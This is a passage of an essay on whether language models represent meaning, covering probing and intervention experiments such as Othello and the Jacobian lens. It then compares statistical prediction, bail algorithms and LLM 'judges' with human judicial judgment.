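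A more serious difficulty is that, as Bender and Koller defend the claim, no success at translation could count against it. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) calls the proof convincing under some mainstream definitions of meaning but not others. If meaning is a link to something outside language, then a translation program works without meaning even if it interprets every sentence by consulting a rich internal model of the world, as long as it built that model from text. Bender and Koller come close to accepting this. They grant that accurate translation by a system that had read only separate texts in the two languages would seem to contradict their conclusion, but they reply that it would show that translation doesn't require understanding.

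Researchers can test whether predicting text leads a network to build an internal model of what the text describes. Whether such a model deserves the name "meaning" is a separate dispute. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) separates the two fairly well. It agrees that a language model with access only to text couldn't recognize a bear, but holds that the model could in principle master language much as a person does. It also objects that an octopus who joins a conversation out of loneliness must already have some idea of what communication is.

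### How a probe and an intervention work

The best-known early test used the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board, and each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line, which flips the trapped discs to the mover's color. In *Emergent World Representations* (2023), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network on 20 million games, each written as a list of squares, with no information about the board, the disc colors or the rules. After training, about one in 10,000 of the moves it predicted was illegal. Memorization alone can't explain this result, because a second network trained without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves did almost as well on such games.

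Li and colleagues then trained a probe, a second and much smaller network, to predict whether each square was black, white or empty from the numbers inside the first network partway through a game. On new games, the best probe misclassified about 1.7 percent of squares. A probe trained the same way on a network with random parameters misclassified about a quarter of them. So training had put information about the board into the first network.

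But a probe can show that information is present in the network, not that the network uses it. To test whether the network used its board, the researchers adjusted its internal numbers until the probe's output indicated that one disc had changed color, without changing the list of moves. The network then proposed moves that were legal on the altered board, with an average of about 0.12 errors per position. Its original proposals averaged 2.68 errors when checked against the same board. It did equally well on positions that no real game could reach, which it could not have memorized from training.

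Neel Nanda and colleagues found later in 2023 that a much simpler probe worked if it classified discs by whether they belonged to the player about to move, rather than by colour. Li's team had expected the network itself to sort discs by colour, but it sorted them by whether they belonged to that player. This is a mild case of what Coelho Mollo and Millière meant by alien content, and the researchers could still discover it.

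These experiments refute the simplest account of text prediction, in which a network learns only which symbols tend to follow which. They don't show that the network's internal board refers to any actual board. The network's states would fit a mirror image of the board equally well, and the researchers supplied the connection to the actual board when they trained the probe on labeled positions. Othello is also an unusually favorable case, because the rules and the moves determine the position of every disc, whereas no list of sentences about a family determines how much a son grieved for his mother.

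### Concepts inside Claude

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic looked for concepts that full-sized language models use in reaching an answer but don't write down. A language model passes each token through a series of layers, and each layer updates a long list of numbers. At the last layer these numbers determine the next token, but their role in the middle layers is much less obvious.

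The team's method, the Jacobian lens, measures which words a pattern of numbers in a middle layer makes the model more likely to say. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives that records how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. The researchers calculated one table for each layer and averaged it over 1,000 sample texts to capture a pattern's usual effect on present and later words, rather than its effect in one sentence. They apply the averaged table to the numbers at some point in a text to get a ranked list of words, though the model may not be about to say any of them.

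One prompt reads "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" is in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it appears in the lens in the middle layers. The researchers then replaced the pattern for "spider" with the pattern for "ant" and left everything else unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. They tried this with 50 such prompts, each time replacing the unspoken concept with another of the same type. The answer changed to fit the replacement in 54 percent of cases with Haiku 4.5, the smallest model, and in 70 percent with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

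Exchanging the two animals took effect about 17 percent earlier in the network than exchanging the two numbers, which suggests that the model first identifies the animal and then determines how many legs it has. If the pattern for "spider" already included part of the pattern for "8", so that the researchers had only inserted a different answer, both exchanges should have worked at the same depth.

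The researchers also tested whether the lens had found the part of the model's state that determines its answers. They built a second representation of each unspoken concept without using the lens, and split it into a part the lens could read and a remainder. The readable part accounted for only 10 to 15 percent of the variation, but swapping it changed the answer on 61 percent of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder changed the answer on 28 percent, and that rate fell to 6 percent when the researchers stopped the remainder from feeding back into the readable part.

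The same replacement can change the model's answers to many different questions. After the researchers replaced "France" with "China", the model gave China's capital, language or continent, depending on what the prompt asked for. This roughly fits the philosophical view that a word's meaning comes from its role in inference, because a single internal state supports many of the inferences that people make with the word. However, the method is unreliable. It succeeded in 76 of 192 trials across countries, months, animals and number words, or 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and badly for numbers.

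In another experiment, researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" while the model processed a passage in Spanish. The model answered that the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to, and it detected a French sentence the researchers had inserted. So the model had at least two ways of handling the same fact, one for continuing the text in Spanish and another for answering questions about the language.

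Gurnee and colleagues call the set of patterns that the lens can read the J-space, and they compare it to a global workspace. Global workspace theory holds that the brain runs many specialized processes in parallel and makes information available for speech and deliberate reasoning by broadcasting it to all of them. Suppressing the ten strongest patterns at each point, across a wide band of layers, reduced the model's accuracy on questions like the one about the spider to almost zero, but barely changed its scores on multiple-choice questions and on judging the sentiment of a text. Its translations, summaries and sonnets became worse than those of an unaltered Haiku model. The model did better on arithmetic problems when it could write out its steps, presumably because it no longer had to carry them internally.

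Suppose that a language model in the bail case reads the defendant's explanation and recommends release. Researchers could swap the pattern for "mother" with the pattern for "bar" and see whether the recommendation changed. If it did, they would have evidence that the model had taken the mother into account, which a count of its past successes could not provide. But the lens detects only concepts that have a one-token name, so a neighbor who had raised the defendant might not appear as a single concept. It also gives the concepts as an unordered collection, so "mother", "dying" and "defendant" might all appear without showing who was dying.

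The researchers take no position on whether Claude has subjective experiences. They don't claim that its architecture matches the brain's, since a language model has no obvious equivalent of the separate processes that compete for the workspace, and each pass through its layers runs in one direction. They describe the lens as approximate and incomplete, and they can't make sense of some of its readouts. Their results come from one company's study of its own models. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* collects responses that the company invited, including *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* by Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory. They disclose that they exchanged several rounds of questions with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic while the study was still changing,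 partly in response to what they asked. That probably improved the study, but it isn't independent replication. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model and concludes that the findings don't show whether Claude has experiences.

A defender of Bender and Koller can accept all these results. The lens identifies the "spider" pattern by its tendency to make the model output "spider", so the experiment connects a word with other words and with numbers. Claude has also been trained on more than text, so the 2020 argument doesn't cover it. The results do undermine the idea that manipulating form involves nothing between the prompt and the next word, because the model reaches 8 through a pattern that stands in for the spider.

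### Predicting orbits without gravity

Keyon Vafa and colleagues reached a less favorable conclusion in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They trained a network of the same general kind on the paths of planets in millions of simulated solar systems, until it could predict a planet's next positions very accurately. The planets all moved according to Newton's law of gravitation, in which the force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them.

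To test whether the network had learned the law of gravity, the researchers trained it further on a small number of examples to output the force acting on each planet. This should have been easy if it had learned the law, but its answers were poor. The formula that best fit those answers made no physical sense, and it changed when the researchers used a different sample of solar systems. Three commercial language models of the time also failed a version of the test.

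The team compared the network to Kepler, who described the orbits of the planets decades before Newton explained them. The comparison is useful partly because it shows how little the failure proves, since Kepler understood a great deal about planets without Newton's explanation. A network can predict where a planet goes next from the shape of the planet's path, so its training didn't require it to represent a force. Researchers who want to show that networks never learn causes would have to find the same failure in a task that can't be done well without learning causes.

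Vafa and colleagues also went back to Othello. They trained a network that had learned the game to reconstruct whole boards, and found that the boards it got wrong often allowed the same next moves as the right ones. The network seems to have learned as much about the board as it needed to predict legal moves, and to have represented the rest less accurately. This doesn't contradict the earlier interventions, which altered discs and measured the effect on legal moves, but it does mean that "the network has a model of the board" slightly overstated what the network had learned.

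In a bail program, the equivalent would be a network that predicts missed court dates from addresses and ages without representing anything about why people miss them. It might do this very well, but it would do poorly on a slightly different question, such as whether a defendant would turn up if the court sent him a reminder and paid his bus fare.

### Rating the news

A machine can also agree with people while relying on different evidence. In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025), Edoardo Loru and colleagues asked six language models to rate the reliability of news outlets and compared the results with ratings from two professional rating organizations, NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check. They also had models and ordinary people follow the same procedure of choosing criteria, retrieving material from a site and justifying a rating.

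The models' ratings largely matched the experts', but the models' criteria differed consistently from those of the human participants. Loru and colleagues suggest that the models relied on associations between words and reliability rather than on reasoning about each outlet. For example, a model might rate a site as unreliable because its vocabulary resembles that of other poorly rated sites, whereas a person might distrust it because it names no sources for a serious accusation. The researchers also found that the models treated outlets differently depending on the outlets' politics.

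This would matter to a court, because it is the situation Weizenbaum described, in which a machine reaches the "correct" decision on other grounds. The evidence is only suggestive. The study compared the criteria that people and models displayed, and the earlier discussion of judges gives some reason to doubt that people use the criteria they state. The models' training data may also have included published ratings of the better-known outlets. An intervention like the one with the spider would be a better test. Researchers could alter a model's representation of whether an article names its sources, keep the vocabulary the same, and see whether the rating changed.

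### Seven differences between people and models

*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) builds a general theory on findings like these. It divides human judgment into seven stages and matches each with something that happens in a language model. Walter Quattrociocchi also worked on the study of news ratings.

| Difference | In a person | In a language model |
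|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Information from the senses and other people | A text prompt |
| Parsing | Making sense of a situation | Splitting text into tokens |
| Experience | Memory, intuitions and learned concepts | Patterns in the vectors that represent words |
| Motivation | Emotions and goals | Statistical inference through the layers |
| Causal reasoning | Reasoning and combining information | Combining parts of the text |
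| Metacognition | Noticing one's own errors and doubts | Forced confidence and invented facts |
| Value | Judgment that is sensitive to values | Predicting probabilities |

"Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence" describes text generation as a walk on a graph. The points of the graph are tokens, the links carry probabilities the model has learned, and an answer is the path the model happens to take. Nothing in this description distinguishes a true continuation from a false one, since both are samples from the same distribution. The paper calls the resulting danger "epistemia", in which a plausible answer gives someone the feeling of knowing something without the work of judging it.

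The warning is sensible. The walk on a graph is less helpful, because it describes a model's output but not how the model calculates the probabilities. A person's conversation could also be described as a path through the dictionary, with a probability for each next word given everything said so far, but we couldn't learn from that description whether she understood the conversation. The claim that language models do not track causal structure or represent the world concerns their internal workings. The orbit experiment supports this claim in one case, but the Othello interventions count against it in another, so it can't follow from the way such models produce text.

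Some of their examples also compare a person who has a lot of information with a model that has very little. They write that a model reading a transcript may miss the threat in "say that again and see what happens", whereas people would hear it in the speaker's voice. But a person who had only the transcript wouldn't hear the voice either. Their example for parsing is a program that splits "therapist" into "the rapist". But splitting the text is only the first step, and later layers recombine the pieces based on the whole sentence.

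In *Beyond Epistemia* (July 2026), Cabitza and Colombo turn this into a general objection. They accept the warning but think it rests on the wrong comparison. Quattrociocchi and colleagues compare a human being who has a body, a history, and colleagues and institutions that correct her mistakes with a bare model, without the people who trained it, the documents it can look up or the users who check its answers. Much of the difference between the two columns therefore comes from how the comparison was set up.

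Cabitza and Colombo also doubt that the paired entries in such a table correspond. Moving a pen is necessary for writing a legal argument, but it isn't an inferior version of interpreting the argument. Similarly, splitting text into tokens isn't an inferior version of seeing what is going on in a room. They would instead compare whole practices, such as a newsroom that uses a language model and one that doesn't.

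This is a good objection to the table, though the differences remain. Cabitza and Colombo agree that a language model has no lived world, no purposes of its own and no responsibility for what it produces. But they argue that a telescope lacks these things too, and astronomers still learn from it because they have ways of checking what they see. A court could likewise ask who checks its bail program's recommendations, and how. One drawback of the comparison they recommend is that researchers who study only the whole practice may find that it works without learning whether the model contributes judgment or only well-chosen words for someone else to judge.

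### Whether readers supply the meaning

Cabitza and Colombo are among those who give a third answer to the question of what a machine's words mean. They hold that the words get their meaning when somebody reads and uses them, so there is no need to look for it inside the machine. Weizenbaum said something similar about ELIZA's users, and Bender's 2026 article explains why the effect is so hard to resist. People make sense of any sentence by asking what someone with the author's knowledge and beliefs must have been trying to say, so they reflexively imagine a mind behind the text.

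Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, makes the most uncompromising version of the argument. Like Winograd and Flores, he thinks that only the people in a conversation with a computer take on commitments. He adds that only people decide whether an output is correct, and that it has no standing until one of them takes it up. He discusses an experiment in which Jack Lindsey inserted a concept into a model's internal state and the model sometimes, though very unreliably, reported noticing it. Fenoglio replies that the criterion for making a commitment is "not behavioral but positional". In his view, a person makes a commitment by holding a position in a practice where others can challenge her, and no test of a model's abilities could show that it holds such a position. He leaves open whether future institutions could give a machine one.

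Scholars of literature and history make a gentler version of this argument. *Computational Hermeneutics* (Kommers, Ahnert and colleagues, 2026) draws on hermeneutics, the theory of interpretation, which holds that meaning arises between a work and its interpreter. A reader today inevitably finds something different in *Huckleberry Finn* from what its first American readers found. The paper adds that language models also "do" interpretation, though not as people do. A model repeatedly adjusts how it represents each word in light of the whole passage, and the passage in light of its words, much as a critic moves between a line and the poem.

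If meaning always depends on a reader, however, then *Huckleberry Finn* needs one as much as a chatbot's reply does, and this dependence can't be what separates people from machines. Fenoglio avoids this problem by using accountability to distinguish them. But a two-year-old who shouts "dog!" when one runs into the kitchen seems to mean something by it, and nobody holds her to her commitments yet. Perhaps her word has meaning because adults are already teaching her to be accountable for what she says, by correcting her when she calls a cat a dog. People correct language models too, and the correction changes the models' later output.

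A reader can give the numeral 6 its meaning, but she didn't cause the model to produce 6 instead of 8 when researchers exchanged a spider for an ant, because nobody was reading anything at that point. Tea leaves and barometers both need someone to interpret them. The reader of tea leaves contributes everything, and her predictions come true no more often than guesses. A barometer needs a reader to supply the idea of rain, but its mercury provides information about the air. ELIZA's remark about the boyfriend and the bullies was close to tea leaves. A current language model is at least comparable to a barometer, because its answers are right far more often than a reader's generous interpretation could explain.

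Lupyan (2025), a psychologist, argues in *Large language models have learned to use language* that using language well is all there is to having learned it. His five-year-old uses it well but couldn't diagram a sentence. He thinks it insults the 800 million people who use ChatGPT each week to suppose that they can't tell competent speech from parroting. But the number of satisfied users is weak evidence, since ELIZA also convinced some of its users that it understood them. Lupyan's preliminary tests are more relevant. Models trained only to predict text had trouble producing grammatical nonsense on request. They could do it after a little further training on ordinary instructions, which included no examples of judging grammar. If this result holds up, the models had already learned most of what they needed from the text, and the later training let them use it when asked.

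### Representation, understanding and mattering

The Othello and spider experiments are mainly evidence about representation, that is, about whether a network has internal states that carry information about something and guide what it does next. They show that some networks do, so critics who expected only surface patterns have reason to change their minds. The orbit experiment is a reason for enthusiasts not to assume that every network that predicts well has found the underlying law.

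Understanding requires more than this, because someone who understands a fact can use it for new purposes. The evidence that models can do so is mixed. Exchanging France for China changed the answers to several different questions, but the method failed in almost half of the trials even at double strength. The orbit network couldn't apply what it had learned to a new task. The news ratings suggest that models may reach a familiar conclusion by a method that would fail for an unfamiliar outlet.

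Bender and Koller's claim would be hard to defend if a model trained only on text could learn to name thousands of objects in photographs after seeing labels for a few dozen. It would then have learned most of the relation between words and things from text, and needed the labelled photographs only to line the two up. People who credit language models with understanding would have reason to doubt their view if researchers repeated the orbit test on much larger models, in many subjects, and kept finding rules of thumb that failed when the task changed. Two programs that repair a fault by exchanging messages nobody reads would be a difficult case for the view that readers supply the meaning. Fenoglio could answer that the messages matter only because a person wanted the repair, but he would still have to explain how they helped bring it about.

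None of these results yet bears on whether anything matters to the system. The closest is another experiment by Gurnee and colleagues, who suppressed part of the J-space while a model described its stream of consciousness. The model still wrote fluently, but the language of thinking and feeling mostly gave way to a flat, mechanical account. The same thing happened when they asked it to describe a person opening a letter from someone she hadn't heard from in years. So the suppressed patterns help the model write about experience, whether it is describing itself or someone else. This doesn't show that the model feels anything, since a novelist can describe a toothache without having one.

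Experiments of this kind measure what information a model's internal state carries and what effects that state has. Researchers would have to agree on what caring does, or what it is made of, before they could use these experiments to learn whether a model cares about anything. A functionalist could accept as evidence of caring a state that persisted across very different tasks, determined what the model noticed, and led it to give up other goals to protect something. Bishop and Nasuto, who tie consciousness to metabolism, would not accept any finding about a language model's internal states, because the model has no metabolism.

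## Whether calculated decisions are better than human judgment

A court administrator who wants fewer people in jail can compare a program's decisions with the judges' decisions and use whichever turn out better, without finding out whether anything matters to the program. Psychologists were making this argument more than a decade before ELIZA, in defense of calculations simple enough for a clerk to do with a pencil.

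### Clinical and statistical prediction

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of making predictions about people. Suppose a parole board wants to know whether a prisoner will commit another crime. Under the clinical method, someone reads his file, perhaps discusses it with colleagues, and forms an opinion. Under the statistical or mechanical method, a clerk enters facts from the file into a fixed formula, which calculates the prediction. The methods differ in how they combine information, but both can use the same information, including an interviewer's impression of the prisoner, which can be entered into the formula as a number.

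Meehl found roughly twenty studies that compared formulas with expert judgment, and in nearly all of them the formula did at least as well as the experts. Grove and Meehl later assembled 136 studies on a wide range of subjects and concluded, in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, that the mechanical method was "almost invariably equal to or superior to" the clinical one. Grove and colleagues published a meta-analysis in 2000, in which mechanical predictions were about 10 percent more accurate on average. The formula was substantially better in 33 to 47 percent of the studies, depending on the analysis, and the experts were substantially better in 6 to 16 percent. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reproduces a summary that gives the experts' share as no more than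 5 percent, which is a little too low.

In many studies, experts and formulas performed about equally well. That result still counts against the experts, because they take years to train and a formula costs almost nothing to use.

The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued in 1979 that even a crude formula can predict better than people do. A linear model multiplies each factor by a weight and adds up the results. Statisticians normally choose the weights that best fit past outcomes, but Dawes showed that much simpler weights often work, such as equal weights for all factors once they are on a common scale. In one example, graduate students at the University of Illinois predicted the grades of first-year students from ten facts about each. The correlation between predicted and actual grades, where 1 is perfect and 0 is useless, averaged 0.33 for the graduate students and was 0.60 for the equally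 weighted formula.

Dawes still saw a role for experts, because somebody has to know which facts matter and whether each makes the outcome more or less likely. People are quite good at this but much worse at combining the facts consistently. *Psychological AI* describes a similar method for predicting whether defendants will appear in court, which selects a few factors, fits weights to past cases and then rounds them. Rounding makes the weights less precise, but it can improve predictions because the exact weights partly reflect chance features of the cases collected.

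### How shifting weights cause mistakes

Suppose three people apply for one job as a court clerk, and each has a test score and an interview score, both out of 10. Records of earlier clerks show that the best available prediction of someone's performance, also out of 10, is 0.6 times the test score plus 0.4 times the interview score. The judge who is hiring prefers to weigh the two scores by feel. For each applicant, she is equally likely to give the test a weight of 0.9 and the interview 0.1, or the test 0.3 and the interview 0.7.

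| Applicant | Test | Interview | Fixed formula | Judge leaning toward the test | Judge leaning toward the interview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 9 | 4 | 7.0 | 8.5 | 5.5 |
| Ben | 5 | 8 | 6.2 | 5.3 | 7.1 |
| Cara | 6 | 5 | 5.6 | 5.9 | 5.3 |

The judge's weights are right on average, since 0.6 is halfway between 0.9 and 0.3. Her two possible scores for each applicant therefore average to the formula's score. But she scores each applicant only once, so the errors don't cancel. Whichever weights she uses, she misjudges Ana by 1.5 points, Ben by 0.9 and Cara by 0.3.

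There are eight equally likely combinations of leanings. Ana comes first in five of them, Ben in two and Cara in one. The judge's hires therefore have an average predicted performance of (5 × 7.0 + 2 × 6.2 + 1 × 5.6) / 8, or about 6.6, while the formula always picks Ana, whose predicted performance is 7.0.

The judge does worse than the formula because she changes the weights for reasons that have nothing to do with the applicants. If she gave Ben's test less weight because his keyboard was broken, she might well do better than the formula. People who defend human judgment usually have changes like this in mind, but the studies suggest that irrelevant changes are more common than they think.

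### Noise

If one judge always leaned toward the test and another toward the interview, each would be consistent, but Ana's score would depend on which judge she got. In their 2021 book *Noise*, Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call this unwanted scatter noise and distinguish it from bias, which is an average error in one direction. If noise is measured as a standard deviation, the average squared error over many judgments of a case equals the square of the bias plus the square of the noise. Ana's scores of 8.5 and 5.5 average to 7.0, so they have no bias, but their average squared error is still 2.25.

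The book describes an older study in which 208 federal judges sentenced the same 16 hypothetical defendants. The judges unanimously chose prison in only three cases. The average sentence was seven years, and two randomly chosen judges differed by nearly four years on average in the same case. A defendant's sentence therefore depends partly on which judge the court happens to assign him.

*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compares the sentences of 123 retired judges with those of GPT, Gemini and Claude in two fictional cases involving rape and violence. The models' sentences varied much less than the judges'. They were also closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were, which the paper presents as a sign that models can sentence more accurately.

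A model that comes closer than individual judges to their average sentence isn't necessarily more accurate, because the average may be wrong. Suppose three judges give sentences of 4, 6 and 8 years, and a model gives 6.5. The model is half a year from the judges' average of 6. But if the right sentence is 4 years, the model is wrong by 2.5 years, while the judges are wrong by 2 years on average and one of them is exactly right. The experiment provides good evidence that the models are less noisy than the judges, but almost none about whether the models are biased.

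### The New York bail study

Bail is a better test than sentencing because a court eventually learns whether a released defendant returned. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) used records of about 758,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They trained a program to predict whether a defendant would fail to appear, using his age, current charge and criminal record but not his race, and then tested it on cases not used in training. New York law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would not return, so the paper's main results use "crime" as shorthand for failing to appear.

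The judges seem to have misjudged many of the riskiest defendants. They released nearly half of the 1 percent whom the program rated most likely to miss court, and more than half of those released did not return. A preference for leniency can't fully explain this, because the same judges jailed people with much lower predicted risk.

Comparing the program with the judges is hard because nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done if released, a problem that *The Selective Labels Problem* illustrates with this same example. A judge might jail a man with a clean record because he told her in court that he was about to leave the country. The program, which has only his record, would release him, but because he was actually jailed, the researchers would have no missed court date to count against it.

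Kleinberg and colleagues got around part of this problem because courts assigned cases to judges almost at random, and some judges were stricter than others. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80 of a similar 100. The researchers know how the lenient judge's 90 behaved, so they have the program pick the 10 riskiest of them for jail and compare the remaining 80 with the strict judge's 80. If fewer of the program's 80 miss court, the program chose better than the strict judge.

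In a simulation, a court could use the program to reduce crime by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or to reduce jailing by up to 41.9 percent without increasing crime. Every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and the program could achieve these gains while reducing racial disparities in who went to jail.

The gains are estimates of what would have happened if judges had followed the program's advice, and no judge actually released anybody on that basis. The simulation also has to infer how jailed defendants would have behaved from how similar defendants behaved after release. If judges had good reasons for jailing people that didn't appear in the records, the estimated gains are too high. The comparison between lenient and strict judges makes it unlikely that such reasons explain all of the gains, but it can only test the effect of jailing more people, not of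 releasing people whom even the lenient judges jailed.

Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports Ashesh Rambachan's estimate that at least 20 percent of New York City's judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct from defendants' characteristics. Systematic mistakes are repeated rather than random, so a court couldn't correct them by asking a judge to be more consistent.

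### COMPAS and the online volunteers

COMPAS is a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, found that it was no more accurate or fair than people with little or no expertise in criminal justice. They recruited 400 people online and gave each 50 short descriptions of real defendants. The participants were right 62 percent of the time on average, and COMPAS 65 percent.

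Critics of automated decisions often cite this study, which reflects poorly on COMPAS but doesn't refute Meehl or Dawes. Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018) adds that a formula using only a defendant's age and number of prior convictions was as accurate as COMPAS, which uses over a hundred pieces of information. Dawes would have expected this result. A court that adopted the two-factor formula because of the study would still be delegating the prediction to a calculation.

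The study also made the task unusually easy for people. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) point out in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* that participants received only a few highly relevant facts about each defendant and learned after every prediction whether they had been right. A judge has a thick file of facts that may not matter, and often never learns whether the defendant reoffended. Before changing these conditions, Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment and got nearly the same result, with people correct 64 percent of the time and COMPAS 65 percent.

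Only 11 percent of the defendants were rearrested for violent crime. When the researchers asked about this risk, COMPAS was right 89 percent of the time, which anyone could match by predicting that nobody would be rearrested. People were right 83 percent of the time if they learned the outcomes as they went along, and 60 percent if they did not. They overestimated the risk even though the researchers had repeatedly told them how rare rearrest was.

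Ranking the defendants by risk is a better test. Lin and colleagues used data from a southwestern state where 9 percent of people returned to prison, and gave some participants a fuller description of each defendant that covered matters such as employment and drug use. The half of the defendants these participants rated riskiest included 58 percent of those who later returned to prison, compared with the 50 percent expected from a random half. The figure was 74 percent when defendants were ranked by a standard risk checklist and 80 percent when they were ranked by the researchers' own formula. The extra information improved the formula's ranking but hardly helped the participants. This counts against the view that people do better than a formula because they can consider the whole case.

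The participants were not judges, and none had met the defendants. Scientific American reports that researchers from the earlier study contested the new results. The New York data are more useful evidence about judges than either experiment, because real judges made those decisions with the defendants in front of them.

### Language models as judges

A bail program makes one prediction, while language models can attempt most of what a judge does, including applying the law to facts and writing an opinion. Because no later event shows whether the answer was right for much of this work, researchers have compared the models with judges.

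In *Judge AI* (2025), Posner and Saran tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, with an experiment previously run on 31 US federal judges. The judges decided a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case. The experimenters varied whether the materials portrayed the defendant sympathetically and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent (earlier rulings on the same legal point). A judge who strictly followed the law would respond to precedent and ignore the sympathetic portrayal.

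In an experiment on judicial decisions, sympathy influenced the judges but not GPT-4o. Law students who had taken part in the same experiment decided much as the model did. Posner and Saran rewrote the model's instructions several times to make it act more like a human judge, without success.

The result can support either side. Two people who committed the same war crime should get the same verdict even if one of them is more likable, so the model seems fairer. But general rules sometimes give bad results in particular cases, and an experienced judge may sense this when a student doesn't. According to the Washington Post column excerpted in University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, the experiment shows either the fallibility of human judges or their "superior wisdom", and perhaps both.

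The experiment can't show which reading is correct without a theory of what judges are for. The sympathy it involved is also easy to criticize, because whether a war-crimes defendant seems likable has little to do with whether he is guilty. In the bail case, by contrast, the defendant's reason for missing court is relevant to whether he will miss it again, so a judge who responds to his mother's death is not necessarily letting her feelings distract her from the law.

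Later experiments found a similar pattern in more models. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with lay people and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments covering about 50,000 decisions. In the cases, a legal rule conflicted with what seemed just in the circumstances. People tended to balance the two. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the law when told to decide by justice. Asking the models to consider sympathy, or to predict what a judge would do, made them somewhat less rigid.

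This result casts more doubt on the models' judgment than the war crimes result does, because judgment consists of this kind of weighing. The models seem to have treated the instructions as a choice between two rules. But the experiments show only that these models, from 2024 and 2025, did not balance law and justice under the particular instructions they were given, not that language models are unable to do so.

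In a lecture in April 2026, Eric Posner reported another experiment, on cases in which a court must decide which state's or country's law applies. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* says that the human judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes made factual or legal errors, while the models applied the rules consistently and made no mistakes. Posner still didn't want the models to be judges, because he thought they were rigid about rules in the way law students are.

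Posner suggested that the models are formalists because they learn from the "official story" of the law. Judges don't always write down their real grounds, so a model trained on their opinions learns the legal reasons they gave but not what else influenced them. If he is right, the models decide cases the way judges claim to, and people who find the result disturbing may be reacting partly to the fact that judges don't always decide cases that way themselves.

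### Rearrest is not crime

Critics object that these comparisons rely on court records, which may not measure what people care about. Suppose 100 men in each of two neighborhoods are released, and 20 in each commit another crime. The police patrol the first neighborhood more heavily, so they catch 10 of the 20 there but only 5 in the second. A program trained on the arrests will rate men from the first neighborhood as twice as likely to commit another crime. If researchers then test it against new arrests made under the same patrols, its predictions will appear accurate.

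Most of the studies that tested COMPAS used rearrest as the outcome, and rearrests depend partly on how the police patrol. This is a serious objection to both COMPAS and the studies. More data won't help if the police keep patrolling in the same way. Leaving race out of the data isn't enough either. A bail algorithm in New York can still discriminate against Black defendants, because other facts in their records are related to race.

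The objection is weaker against the main New York results, since a court knows fairly well who failed to appear. But failure to appear is also an imperfect measure of what bail is meant to prevent. It includes both a defendant who fled the country and one who stayed with his dying mother. If the court's aim is to stop people from evading justice, a program that predicts missed dates will wrongly flag some people who are likely to miss court only because their buses are unreliable.

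Human judges have the same problem. They see the same arrest records, and they hear much more often about defendants they released who then committed murder than about defendants they jailed unnecessarily. A judge may have a better aim than predicting rearrest, but nobody can check how often she achieves it. Kleinberg and colleagues could at least test their program against several outcomes, including violent crime, because they had specified what it was predicting.

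### Meehl's broken leg

Meehl described the best-known exception to his own argument. In his example, a formula gives a 90 percent probability that a professor will go to the movies tonight, but the family doctor mentions that the professor has just broken his leg. Anyone sensible would then disregard the formula. It has no term for broken legs because they are too rare for anyone to have estimated a weight for them.

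The judge who hears about the deathbed seems to have a case like the professor's broken leg, since the program records that the defendant missed a court date but not why. But she needs to know more than whether the story is true. The broken leg almost certainly keeps the professor at home, whereas a good excuse for one missed date doesn't guarantee that the defendant will attend the next. The judge could be right to forgive him and still misjudge the risk that he'll miss another date.

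People who are allowed to override a formula tend to see exceptions where there are none. Economists measured this by comparing American bail judges who overrode an algorithm with what the algorithm would have achieved at each judge's release rate, so that no judge looked better or worse merely for being stricter. About 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most overrode it in ways that were no better than random. The remaining 10 percent did better.

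Some cases involve unusual facts that a program doesn't account for, and some judges can spot them. This supports letting people override the program only if the court can find out which judges are good at this. It doesn't support a general rule that a person should have the last word because she might notice something, at least if the aim is to make fewer mistakes.

Language models complicate the objection, because a model may take account of a broken leg that the defendant mentions, even without a column for it. But it lacks an advantage of Meehl's formulas, whose users fixed the weights in advance and tested them against what happened. When someone asks a language model whether to release a defendant, nobody has fixed the weights it will give to his age, his record and his mother, or checked its answers against who later came to court. In that respect, although it calculates, it is more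 like Meehl's clinicians than his formulas. The 136 studies support using a tested bail formula, but they provide very little support for asking a chatbot. People could come to trust a model as much, but they would first need to test it on cases like those in New York.

### Who chooses the weights

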